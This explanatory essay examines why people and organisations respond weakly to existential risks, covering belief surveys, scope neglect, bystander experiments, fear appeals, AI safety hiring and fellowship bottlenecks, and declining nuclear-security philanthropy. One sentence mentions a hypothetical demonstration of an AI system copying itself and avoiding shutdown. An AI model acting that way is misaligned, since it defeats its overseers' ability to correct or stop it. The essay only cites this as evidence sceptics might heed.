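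Newcomers seem easier to persuade than people who already have a position. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after a talk and discussion of about an hour on the case that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Of 15 people who had previously heard a little about the argument, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. The survey had no control group and did not measure what the audience did afterwards, and Soares gave the talk himself. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned, but reading about the subject could be either a cause or a result of concern.

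So information can probably strengthen belief among people who are new to a danger, but it does much less for those who have already heard the arguments and rejected them. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 project said they would respond to demonstrations, such as a test in which an AI system copied itself and avoided shutdown. But weak belief cannot fully explain inaction. Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit reasoning implies that even the superforecasters' estimate of 1 per cent would justify large spending on a programme that could remove a small part of the risk.

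### How people judge the size of the loss

A person may believe in a danger and still respond to it as though it were much smaller. Psychologists call one form of this scope neglect, the tendency to value a benefit almost without regard to its size. In the usual example, a survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay for nets to stop migratory birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were 80, 78 and 88 dollars respectively. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues later suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil and pay according to how that picture makes them feel.

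Critics dispute that the bird survey shows people ignore numbers. Michael Hanemann, an environmental economist, pointed out that the questionnaire also described the birds as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the whole population. Someone who cared about the population's survival could reasonably treat all three as small. The researchers also questioned people in shopping malls, which gave them little time to think. Exxon, which faced claims for damage from the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill, had paid for the research and stood to gain if courts distrusted such surveys. In 1997 the economist Richard Carson reviewed the wider literature and found that respondents in most surveys were willing to pay more for larger benefits. However, the increases are often far less than proportional, so a weaker version of scope neglect survives the criticism.

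In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit posed a further question about human extinction, comparing a world with no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of this to members of the public, with 80 per cent of people dying in the middle case. Nearly everyone ranked the three outcomes in the expected order. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or between 80 and 100 per cent dying.

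With eight billion people alive, the first step adds 6.4 billion deaths and the second adds 1.6 billion, so someone who counts only deaths should find the first difference greater. Someone who also counts the people who could live in the future should usually find the second greater, because humanity can recover from the middle case. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad. They changed the description for some groups to learn why most people did not choose it.

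| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad, UK | Found extinction uniquely bad, US |
|---|---|---|
| People die, with no further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| People die, with a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| People die, and any survivors' descendants will live in a utopia | 77% | 67% |

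The zebra and sterility versions weaken sympathy for the immediate victims, and more people who read them noticed what extinction adds, although the sterility result in the American sample could be due to chance. A reminder of a few sentences doubled the share who noticed this in both countries. People had apparently overlooked the long term rather than decided that it did not count.

Of 28 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, 24 judged extinction uniquely bad without being prompted. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgement may be a key motive for taking up the work. But the sample is tiny, and most of these people probably came across Parfit's argument through the movement they had joined, so they may have formed the judgement after committing to the cause. People also hardly need to think extinction uniquely bad to want to prevent nuclear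 war or a pandemic, since the prospect of billions of deaths is reason enough.

People's priorities have been harder to change than their judgements. When Coleman and colleagues asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. The standard deviation of its rank, a measure of how widely answers vary, was 2.7. It would have been 2.3 if everyone had placed extinction at random, and it can only be higher than that when answers cluster towards the two ends. Some people evidently put extinction at or near the top, and a larger number put it near the bottom.

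Two experiments then tested ways to raise the priority people gave to preventing extinction. In the first, half of the 1,000 participants began by saying how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority. The comparison was meant to highlight how much worse the death of everyone would be. It lowered the median probability of extinction that people required from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but made no detectable difference to their choices between spending on extinction risk and spending on healthcare, education and other current problems.

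In the second experiment, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. The lesson did not change their priorities. Unexpectedly, though, their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 per cent, compared with 12 per cent among those who did not take the lesson. Learning the calculation seems to have made them more cautious about estimating the probability.

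Coleman and colleagues think that priorities may be relatively fixed, but their data give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer current problems) to +3 (strongly prefer preventing extinction), the untrained group averaged +0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second. The two experiments recruited different people and asked the questions in a different order, and the gap between them is about twelve times the effect of the city comparison. People's priorities, like their probability estimates, may be unstable and still hard to push in a chosen direction. Information changes how bad people say extinction would be, but there is no good evidence yet that it changes what they want done first. The training took only a quarter of an hour online, so it is a weak test of what years of education might do.

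### The effect of other people's calm

People also judge a danger by watching one another. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students to fill in a questionnaire in a small room, then let smoke pour in through a vent. Of 24 students who sat alone, 18 reported it. When a student sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke and carried on writing, only one in ten reported it. In groups of three real participants, someone reported the smoke in three of the eight groups. If each participant had acted as he would have alone, with a 75 per cent chance of reporting the smoke, someone would have reported it in about 98 per cent of groups (1 − 0.25³).

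Most of the students who stayed put later told the experimenters that they had taken the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Each had seen that the others looked calm and concluded that nothing was wrong, while the others drew the same conclusion from his calm.

A second experiment by the same psychologists isolated a different cause. Students talking over an intercom heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Before the seizure ended, 85 per cent of those who thought nobody else could hear it went for help, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. Each student in the second group could suppose that someone else had already gone. They were not copying other people's calm, because they could not see anyone's face. Such people needed to know that helping was their job. Telling them that the danger is real would change little, because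 nobody in the experiment doubted the seizure.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, applied the smoke experiment to them in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. The alarm is only weak evidence of a fire, as most people who hear one assume there is no fire. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish walking out. He expected no such signal for AI that matches human abilities. After each advance, respectable people could still say that the danger was far away, and worried people would keep waiting for permission to react.

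Something close to an alarm came later, in May 2023, when hundreds of AI researchers and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months later, 70 per cent of American voters agreed with the same sentence in a poll that Kestin and Soares cite. It is hard to argue that worry about AI is still embarrassing, yet few voters rank it among their main concerns. Another property of fire alarms, which gets less attention in the essay, is that people who hear one know to walk to the exit.

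Recordings of real emergencies give a more encouraging picture of bystanders. *Would I Be Helped?* (Philpot et al., 2020) examined security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and someone was more likely to intervene when more bystanders were present. This is consistent with the smoke experiment, because a street fight is unmistakable and anyone nearby can see that holding a man back might help. A slow increase in the risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic is much more like smoke from a vent. Most bystanders in the footage also did nothing, and while two or three volunteers are enough to stop a fight, running an inspection agency takes many more people.

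Whether people act may depend on very small differences in how many others they need to see act first. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this in 1978 with a simple model of 100 people. One will protest whatever happens, one will join once one other person is protesting, one will join once two are, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows, and eventually all 100 are protesting. But if the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the first person protests alone. A poll would find practically the same willingness to protest in both groups.

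In such a crowd, mistakes about other people's willingness are harmful, and they appear to be common on climate change. *Globally representative evidence on the actual and perceived support for climate action* (Peter Andre and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Of these, 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. On average, respondents guessed that 43 per cent of their compatriots would say the same, and the average guess was too low in every country.

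The 26-point gap partly reflects how people answer surveys. Nobody had to pay, and respondents may have been guessing what their neighbours would really do, in which case 43 per cent might be nearer the truth than 69. Better evidence comes from an experiment by the same economists in the United States, in which people divided real money between themselves and a climate charity. Those who were first told how many Americans try to fight global warming gave somewhat more, and the effect was strongest among people who doubted that warming was a serious threat. The same gap may not exist for pandemics or nuclear war, because people discuss these much less and may have no idea what their neighbours think about them.

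Where this explanation applies, information can help if it is about other people rather than the danger. A published poll is a weak form of such information. Observers learn more from a visible sacrifice, such as a colleague leaving a job or a ministry committing money. If pledges take effect only after a fixed number of people have signed, nobody has to act first, but the pledges will fail if signatories do not believe that the others will keep their word.

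### The lack of a useful next step

Most people think humanity could reduce the risk of extinction, but few think they could do much about it themselves. In one survey by Coleman and colleagues, 92 per cent of Americans said there were actions humanity could take that would lower the risk at least slightly. In another, people rated how far different actors could reduce it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments scored highest at 5.8, followed by companies at 4.9, social movements and non-profit organisations at about 4, and typical individual citizens, who scored lowest, at 3.0. Someone with these beliefs can be sincerely worried, favour much more public spending and still see no reason to do anything personally.

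Even a firm intention often fails to produce action. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had changed what people intended to do and then measured what they did. The average effect was 0.66 standard deviations on intentions and 0.36 on behaviour. This places a typical person in the treated group above about 75 per cent of the untreated group on intention, but above only about 64 per cent on behaviour. Intentions had less effect where people had little control over the behaviour. Most of the experiments concerned personal habits such as exercise, which people can change without anyone's permission. Someone who intends to work on pandemic preparedness also needs an employer, so the gap between intention and action is probably larger.

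A small, specific plan can help people act on a danger they accept. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students leaflets about tetanus that urged them to get vaccinated. Some leaflets were much more frightening than others, and these did more to change what students said about vaccination but made no difference to how many got vaccinated. Some students also received a campus map with the health centre marked, its opening times, and a request to look at the week's timetable for a free moment. Of these students, 28 per cent were vaccinated, compared with 3 per cent of those who read only the warning. The students were in their final year and must already have known roughly where the health centre was. Another group received the plan without a warning, and none of them got vaccinated, so the plan worked only for people who had a reason to use it.

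Later research on fear appeals, messages that try to change behaviour by frightening people, broadly supports combining a warning with a workable response. Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000) reviewed about a hundred studies and found that strong warnings worked best when they came with a response that people thought they could carry out and thought would protect them. Without one, strong warnings tended to produce defensive reactions, such as denying the danger or avoiding the subject. Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues (2013) reviewed only the few experiments that varied both the threat and the response and measured behaviour. In those experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when people felt able to respond. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) reviewed a much larger set of 248 samples and were less pessimistic. They found that fear appeals had a moderate effect on average and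 a larger one when they included a workable response, and they found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired.

All of this research concerns dangers such as smoking and infection, where frightened people can take steps to protect themselves. Individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves from nuclear war. If people need a map to act on even a tetanus warning, a warning about human extinction that ends by asking them to take the matter seriously will probably lead very few to act.

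Some people who give such warnings do not recommend a specific action because they are unsure which actions would help. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, ended a 2021 series of essays on why this could be the most important century in history with *Call to Vigilance*. He wrote that an author would normally end such a series by giving readers something concrete to do, but that he would not, because on many questions about advanced AI nobody could say with confidence which actions would help and which would do harm. For instance, pressing one's own country to move faster might put a careful developer in the lead, or it might start a race. He asked readers to do the few things that seemed good on almost any view, and otherwise to put themselves in a position to act well when the chance came.

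This advice is honest, and a mistaken campaign could make matters worse. But it is hard to follow, for the reasons the tetanus study illustrates. It sets no date or place, and readers cannot tell whether they have followed it. It also has a drawback that Karnofsky's argument leaves out. A person who is waiting alertly looks the same as one who is not worried, so if a thousand readers take the advice, each will see 999 others who seem unworried.

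The case for waiting also depends on the danger. It is strongest where experts disagree about which direction policy should take, as they do over the pace of AI development. It is much weaker for faster detection of new diseases, which hardly anyone thinks would do harm. People who choose strategies do lack information, and further research can settle some of the disputed questions. Most other people instead lack a specific task offered by an employer or organiser. By 2023 Karnofsky had become more specific and published a list of jobs that might help, including safety research, information security, and posts in government and at AI companies, but a reader who decides to take one still has to be hired.

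## Why do organisations report a shortage of people while most applicants are turned away?

Employers working to reduce existential risk have said for years that they cannot find the right people, while well-qualified applicants say nobody will hire them. In 2018 Berthet and Bramford studied the problem, mainly from the employers' side. They reviewed earlier writing and interviewed more than 20 people, including staff at research institutes, leaders of independent projects and people who hoped to enter the field. They concluded that the central bottleneck was a lack of senior staff. The larger organisations had money but too few experienced people, who had to supervise juniors, recruit, write grant proposals and advise policymakers on top of their own research. Small projects more often lacked money.

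Berthet and Bramford suspected that a lack of senior staff would remain the main bottleneck for no more than three years if the field immediately put suitable resources into recruiting them. They based this guess on anonymous interviews, and they had helped set up a consultancy that offered to do such work. They also described an obstacle that better recruitment might not remove. Established scientists saw joining the field as a risky career move because it had little prestige, and it had little prestige partly because few established scientists worked in it.

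*After one year of applying for EA jobs* (2019) describes the same period from an applicant's side. "EA" stands for effective altruism, the movement most of the employers belonged to. The pseudonymous writer had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had published eight peer-reviewed papers. In twelve months the writer applied for 20 positions, spent about 300 hours on the applications and received no offer. The writer abandoned three applications, one employer decided to hire nobody, another never replied, and the other 15 applications were rejected. One of the rejected applications, to a research programme in Oxford, took 50 hours. Another applicant commented under the post that they had won a place on that programme after 30 hours of work.

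In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed what people in AI safety had published about hiring over roughly the previous three years and found that organisations still struggled to recruit senior researchers, research managers and heads of operations. Yet between 2,000 and 2,500 people were due to complete research fellowships (paid training programmes lasting some months) in 2026 alone, more than the estimated number already working in the field. Many of these fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants.

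Job advertisements show a similar imbalance. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open posts at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. About four of them (6 per cent) were open to people early in their careers, while 46 per cent had explicitly senior titles. A single-day count exaggerates the difference, because posts that are hard to fill stay open longer. If senior posts take six months to fill and junior posts take one, an employer that advertises equal numbers of each over a year will have six times as many senior posts open on a typical day.

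The 2018 forecast may have failed because its condition was never met. Donors have put at least 70 million dollars into AI safety talent programmes, and most fellowships train young researchers. Each new junior researcher needs a supervisor, so this money may have raised demand for senior people faster than supply.

### How a shortage of supervisors sustains itself

MATS, a fellowship that pairs researchers in Berkeley and London with experienced mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Their accounts suggest the following cycle:

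1. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the supervision drops.
2. Once the seniors have no time left, an employer with money for another junior has nobody to train that person.
3. The employer therefore hires only people who can already work with little supervision.
4. Most fellows cannot yet do this, or cannot prove it in a three-month project, so few of them get the jobs in which they would learn it.
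5. Few juniors grow into seniors, and the shortage of supervisors continues.

An invented example shows why training more fellows does not break this cycle. A field has 100 seniors, who each supervise two juniors. Juniors stay for five years, so 40 of the 200 finish each year, and half of those become seniors. Ten seniors leave each year, so the field gains ten, a 10% growth rate that would double their number in about seven years. The ten additional seniors create 20 junior places, which with the 40 vacancies makes 60 openings. If 600 fellows apply, one in ten gets a place. If donors pay for 1,200 fellows, only one in twenty gets a place, and the field still has 110 seniors at the end of the year. Recruiting ten experienced supervisors from outside would immediately double the growth in seniors.

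Employers also have a reason to leave training to one another. An employer that spends two years training a junior bears the whole cost, but a competitor can then hire that person. Countries free-ride in the same way when they leave others to pay for a shared defence. Donor-funded fellowships solve part of the problem, but they end long before most people can supervise anyone else. MATS gives limited capacity as the reason for caution, not the fear of losing trained staff, so free-riding is at most a contributing cause.

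Because supervision is scarce, employers also lack the time to correct a hiring mistake. They therefore trust a recommendation from a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than they trust degrees, interviews or even publications. Berthet and Bramford noticed this habit in 2018 and warned that it led employers to overlook talented newcomers.

AI tools may be making this mismatch worse. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), an earlier MATS study, found that AI companies mainly wanted experienced people who could run experiments quickly. Employers still want such people, but they expect to need fewer juniors for this work within two to five years, as AI systems take over more of it. MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers notice when an AI system has written bad code, while juniors often accept it. The judgement employers want therefore comes largely from years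 of practice, and the simpler tasks juniors used to practise on are disappearing.

MATS has a stake in the question because it runs a training programme and asked for donations in the same report. It describes its findings as impressions from interviews rather than measurements. But its account does not favour its own programme, since it implies that another thousand trained juniors would do little good unless somebody can supervise them. MATS is also recruiting for itself. *Recruiting Lead* (2026) advertises for someone to hire more than 40 people a year so that MATS can double its staff.

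### An experienced manager's route in

If the field needs supervisors, it could recruit experienced managers from other fields. Suppose a manager named Ruth has run operations for a group of hospitals for 15 years. She has read about AI, thinks it could cause a catastrophe and wants to help a safety organisation grow.

Ruth's first difficulty is gaining experience. A student can join a university group, take a course and apply for a fellowship, but most fellowships select for research skills, so Ruth is unlikely to get into one. Żurek found few programmes for people who want to run organisations and thinks personal connections are their most promising way in, but Ruth works in a hospital and has no such connections.

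She applies for jobs anyway and finds that employers want evidence that she already knows the field. Some interviewers ask which events a candidate has attended and listen for the right vocabulary. They may also misjudge her professional background. One person with more than 20 years in public health heard repeatedly that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety, although public-health staff often must decide quickly with little information.

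People in the field disagree about how long someone like Ruth would need to learn what she lacks. Several employers thought a competent senior professional could do it in weeks, and one had excellent results from hiring such a person with no background in AI safety. But a former organiser of an AI safety group thought it would take a great deal of individual mentoring. The answer probably depends on the post, because an accountant needs to know very little about AI and someone who chooses which researchers to train needs to know a lot.

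Even if an employer likes Ruth, hiring can be slow. One senior candidate went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Ruth may then decline the job when she sees the terms. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent*, an essay that grew out of interviews with senior people who work on testing and checking AI systems, describes three reasons why people like her do so.

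One obstacle is the length of the contract. Donors often give money for a year at a time, so the employer cannot promise Ruth a job beyond that. She has a mortgage and children, and the essay argues that people at her stage can reasonably expect two years. Even start-ups usually raise enough money for 18 to 24 months, partly to attract such staff.

Pay is another reason. The essay estimates that moving from a well-paid post in a large organisation to a low-paid one in a small organisation can halve a person's salary. If Ruth earns 160,000 dollars plus a bonus of 40,000, and the new job pays 80,000 with no bonus, her income falls by 60 per cent. Charities rarely offer bonuses or shares, so the most successful candidates lose the largest proportion of their income.

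Ruth also has to think about the job after this one. An odd year on a CV does little harm at 25, but by 45 employers look for a larger budget, a larger team or a better-known institution with each move. If the safety organisation closes after a year, a hospital may regard her as someone who ran the office of a six-person charity, and there is no standard next post for her in AI safety.

None of these obstacles has to be severe, because the losses multiply from one stage to the next.

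The essay points out that donors meet these needs for their own staff. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered senior programme officers between 250,000 and 400,000 dollars. But Żurek reports that Coefficient Giving still has trouble finding good people to judge grants, so better pay would not end every shortage. An employer that offers half of Ruth's salary for one year does not yet know whether suitable people are scarce or its offer is too low.

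### Research, policy, operations and leadership

The shortages differ between kinds of work, and so does the quality of the evidence for them. The table draws on Żurek and MATS.

| Kind of work | Training available | People employers find scarce | Evidence for the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Many fellowships, with 2,000 to 2,500 fellows due to finish in 2026 | Senior researchers, research managers, information-security specialists | Interviews with employers, and job advertisements |
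| Policy | About 15 to 20 fellowships, with perhaps several hundred fellows a year | People who know both the technology and government, and experienced political operators | A survey from 2023, a few interviews and unpublished data |
| Operations | Few programmes | Heads of operations and chiefs of staff who also know the field | Employers' accounts and a few interviews |
| Leadership | Mostly by way of research | Directors of existing organisations | Anecdotes |

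The oversupply of junior people is clearest in research. The scarcest people are research managers, who help others plan and finish their projects. Żurek notes that a good research manager need not be a brilliant researcher, so some experienced researchers could do more good by managing. Computer security skills are also in short supply. Nearly half of the AI company posts on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, required them, but few programmes teach them with AI safety in mind. Even experienced outsiders may struggle to join AI companies' safety teams, which often fill engineering posts with existing staff who know the company's systems.

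Policy work has obstacles that training cannot remove. Many posts require living in Washington or Brussels, and some require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree. MATS's interviewees said that technically strong candidates often did not know which agencies exist or how regulations are made. People learn most of this by working in government, so an official with ten years' service already knows what is hardest to teach in a fellowship. Żurek is less certain about hiring for policy work than about anything else in her review, because so little evidence on it has been published.

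Operations jobs are harder to fill the more they involve the field itself. Organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside, but to run a training programme or recruit researchers they usually want someone who knows the people and debates in AI safety. Most candidates are either committed juniors or experienced managers with no connection to the cause. Failing to fill the post of head of operations can delay other appointments, because a good person in that role makes it possible to take on several researchers.

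A shortage of leaders is plausible but hard to detect. When a director leaves and there is no successor, a researcher may take over out of duty, which hides the shortage. Żurek also argues that talented people have little reason to lead in this field. In most companies, the director has more pay and status than the specialists, but in AI safety a technical researcher may have as much of both with less risk. She found no solid data on whether the field has too few directors or founders.

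Żurek had been in AI safety for four months when she published the review, and much of her material came from a few organisations that write a lot, including MATS. Several employers may therefore appear to agree partly because they have read the same reports.

### Nuclear and biological security

Almost all this evidence comes from AI safety, and there appears to be very little like it for nuclear security or biosecurity. Four of the 20 positions that the medical graduate applied for in 2018 and 2019 were in these fields. The Center for Health Security, a research centre in the United States that works on epidemics, interviewed the graduate and then hired nobody. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological dangers, never replied. The graduate was also rejected for a research post at Cambridge and, after 40 hours of work, for a grant for people starting out in biosecurity.

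One person's four applications cannot show whether these fields are short of people. The supervision cycle may also be weaker in them, because biosecurity can draw on public-health agencies, hospitals and university laboratories, and nuclear security on armed forces, ministries and weapons inspectorates. Many of these employers have grades, recognised qualifications and a next post for someone who does well. An epidemiologist of Ruth's age can move between them without starting again. Posts that deal specifically with the worst catastrophes could still be just as scarce.

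### What fellowships achieve

The usual measure of a fellowship is the share of former fellows who work in the field. MATS reports 80 per cent for those who finished before 2025. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, Chris Clay collected the profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships and also reached a preliminary figure of about 80 per cent. He found that 11 per cent had gone on to do another fellowship. Some may have wanted more training, but others had probably failed to find a job.

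"Working in the field" can also include doing independent research. MATS reported that 61 per cent of the 36 fellows in its spring 2024 extension, a further period of research for people who had finished the main programme, were working full-time on AI safety within five months. But a third of the 36 were doing independent research, only 6 per cent were at technical safety organisations and 17 per cent had no job. The fellowship was producing would-be safety researchers faster than employers could hire them.

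Another problem with surveys of former fellows is that people with good news are more likely to reply. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 46 per cent of the people from MATS's first four programmes answered a survey. Of the 72 who replied, 78 per cent were working on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. These figures imply about 157 former fellows, 56 of whom said they were doing such work. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the others were doing it, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. Clay's method is better in this respect, because people have public profiles whether or not they answer surveys.

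Even an accurate figure of 80 per cent would not measure the fellowship's effect. Fellowships choose the applicants most likely to succeed, many of whom would have entered the field another way. Suppose a programme admits 100 people and 80 of them later work in the field. If 60 of those 80 would have done so anyway, the programme has added 20. It may have added fewer if employers would have filled those 20 jobs with equally good people. Both adjustments matter most for junior researchers, who already outnumber the openings. A programme that placed 20 heads of operations would probably add more, because employers have trouble finding other good candidates for that role.

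*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) examined the published results of 17 programmes. None had compared its fellows with similar applicants it had rejected, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. The programmes may have had much less effect than their results suggest. In one survey, 30 per cent of former MATS fellows said they would have taken part without pay, and people that determined might well have entered the field without the programme. The organisers of a large online course roughly estimated that 20 people would not be working on AI safety without it, and counted another 85 whom it had only helped along.

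The audit proposes a cheap test. Most programmes score their applicants, and those who just missed a place are probably about as able as those who just got one. If many more of those who just got a place work in the field 18 months later, the place itself probably made the difference. Most cohorts have only about 12 to 60 people, so several programmes would have to combine their data.

Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, replied in the comments that the programme aims to get people into AI safety faster, even if many would have arrived eventually. He argued that the strongest applicants would take a full-time job if they had one, so the fellowship must offer them something they cannot yet get elsewhere. That is a fair point about their options when they apply, but it does not show where they would be a year later without the fellowship. Kidd also objected to choosing fellows at random, because admitting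 weaker people could waste time the field does not have. The comparison with near misses avoids this problem, since programmes can use applications they have already scored.

Coefficient Giving asked people who were in the field, or likely to join it, what had led them there. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of its staff, gives the results for 2023. Of the 329 respondents, 60 per cent listed a programme or organisation that Coefficient Giving was funding as one of the four main influences on their careers. University groups appeared in 25 per cent of answers, 80,000 Hours in 20 per cent and MATS, which was much smaller then, in 2 per cent.

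The essay warns that these figures may be too high. Coefficient Giving ran the survey and found some respondents through programmes it was funding, so those programmes may have been on their minds when they answered. The survey also included few people who had the same influences but went into other work. If a university group reaches 1,000 students and ten enter the field, all ten may name the group as an influence, but the other 990 will not appear in the results. The survey is better evidence about which kinds of influence matter. The most common answer was a university group, and someone like Ruth left university 20 years ago.

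### Are employers too selective?

When an employer rejects hundreds of applicants and then reports a shortage, critics can object that its standards are the problem. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. MATS had roughly 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers, or one for every 18 applicants. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people in each round who seemed ready to move to the next stage immediately. Żurek says many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for.

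The number of rejections is by itself weak evidence of how many capable candidates the field loses, because most people apply for many jobs. If 25 people all apply for the same 20 posts, each employer hires one and rejects the other 96 per cent, yet 20 of the 25 end up with a job. Measuring the loss would require counting people instead of applications, and nobody seems to have done so.

Employers also say that many applications are worse than they look. AI tools have made it easy to produce a CV that matches an advertisement perfectly, and some candidates could not discuss the experience listed on theirs. One organisation found that people with impressive careers in operations did surprisingly badly in a trial of the work, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. This supports employers' doubts about CVs, but it also suggests that employers who choose by CV will miss good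 people. Reading 670 applications at five minutes each takes 56 hours, and some reviewers spend 30 seconds on each.

Another reply is that the field needs a few exceptional people whom ordinary hiring cannot find. A commenter on Berthet and Bramford's study said he would give up huge resources for a second Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, but had no idea how to select for whatever made Christiano so good. Someone with experience of hiring in finance and AI research answered that judging ability involves guesswork in every field. He thought too few people with relevant doctorates had so far entered AI safety for anyone to call the right skills extremely rare.

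If exceptional people are hard to recognise, though, strict selection will lose some of them. The audit of talent programmes cites a senior researcher who compared his early and later opinions of 60 junior AI safety researchers. His average rating hardly changed, but his rating of an individual typically moved by more than a point on a ten-point scale. He had initially rated the two strongest performers "somewhat above average" and "below average". This is one person's judgement, but it gives some reason to doubt that a cut-off separates good candidates from slightly worse ones.

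The employers' best defence is that a bad hire is costly. Suppose a good hire is worth 100,000 dollars to an organisation and a bad one costs it 150,000, mostly in senior staff time. If an empty post costs nothing, the organisation should hire only a candidate who has more than a 60 per cent chance of doing well. But if leaving the post empty costs 50,000 dollars in lost work, the threshold falls to 40 per cent. Some candidates say that employers openly prefer an empty post to the risk of a bad hire. People who believe that advanced AI may arrive within a few years should consider an empty post unusually costly.

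Better information about candidates would help more than lower standards. MATS's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let employers see four or five times as many people as a three-month fellowship, and a standard written assessment from each fellow's mentor. Employers could also share assessment results, as US federal agencies did under the Presidential Management Fellowship. Graduates of any subject took a single assessment that every agency recognised, followed by two paid years of work. AI safety has no single employer to run such a scheme, but organisations could still agree to accept one another's tests so that candidates would not have to prove the same skills 20 times.

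The shortage of supervision justifies much more caution about hiring juniors than about hiring experienced managers. A weak junior takes up the time of supervisors who are already short of it, whereas a manager like Ruth could take over recruitment, budgets and staff problems from them once she has learned the field. She may also perform badly, and there is too little evidence to say how often such managers do. Paying 20 of them $150,000 a year for two years would cost $6 million, less than a tenth of what donors have already put into AI safety talent programmes. It would give employers far better evidence than another round of CVs.

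## Why does money that donors want to give fail to reach the work?

Donors to AI safety could easily afford such a trial. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who runs a team at Coefficient Giving, wrote that the organisation expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants that year. The money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Dozens of other philanthropists, he added, hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. He thinks most of this money is held up by a shortage of grantmakers, the people who find, judge and recommend projects for a donor. Nuclear security has the opposite problem, with more projects than donors will pay for.

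### What donors give for each danger

Nobody seems to publish a complete total for AI safety funding. In Julian Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), a former member of Muehlhauser's team estimates that grantmakers directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 and would direct more than $1 billion in 2026. New donors are also arriving, including the Hewlett Foundation (2026), which has announced a $100 million initiative on the security problems of AI and other new technologies.

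Philanthropic funding for nuclear issues is far smaller than for AI. It rose from $46 million in 2016 to $84 million in 2018, then fell to $27 million in 2021, according to the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, which cites a database of foundation grants. Yearly totals depend on when foundations record multi-year grants, and the 2021 figure may be incomplete. Even the 2018 total is only about a twelfth of what Coefficient Giving alone expected to spend on AI.

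The nuclear security field has since lost its largest funder, the MacArthur Foundation. In *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation reports giving $460 million over three decades and another $100 million between 2015 and 2020. The later grants came to around $20 million a year, or about two-fifths of all nuclear philanthropy in 2019, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. In 2021 the foundation announced that it would leave the field after giving a final $30 million over three years.

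MacArthur withdrew its funding for an unusual reason. In 2015 it had set out to end the production of material for nuclear weapons and eliminate existing stockpiles of it by 2025. Its board saw significant evidence that grantees had made a difference but no longer saw a path to that goal, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. Governments own nearly all of this material, so no group of charities could have met the deadline. A donor who insists on solving such a problem will eventually stop funding people who are reducing the danger somewhat.

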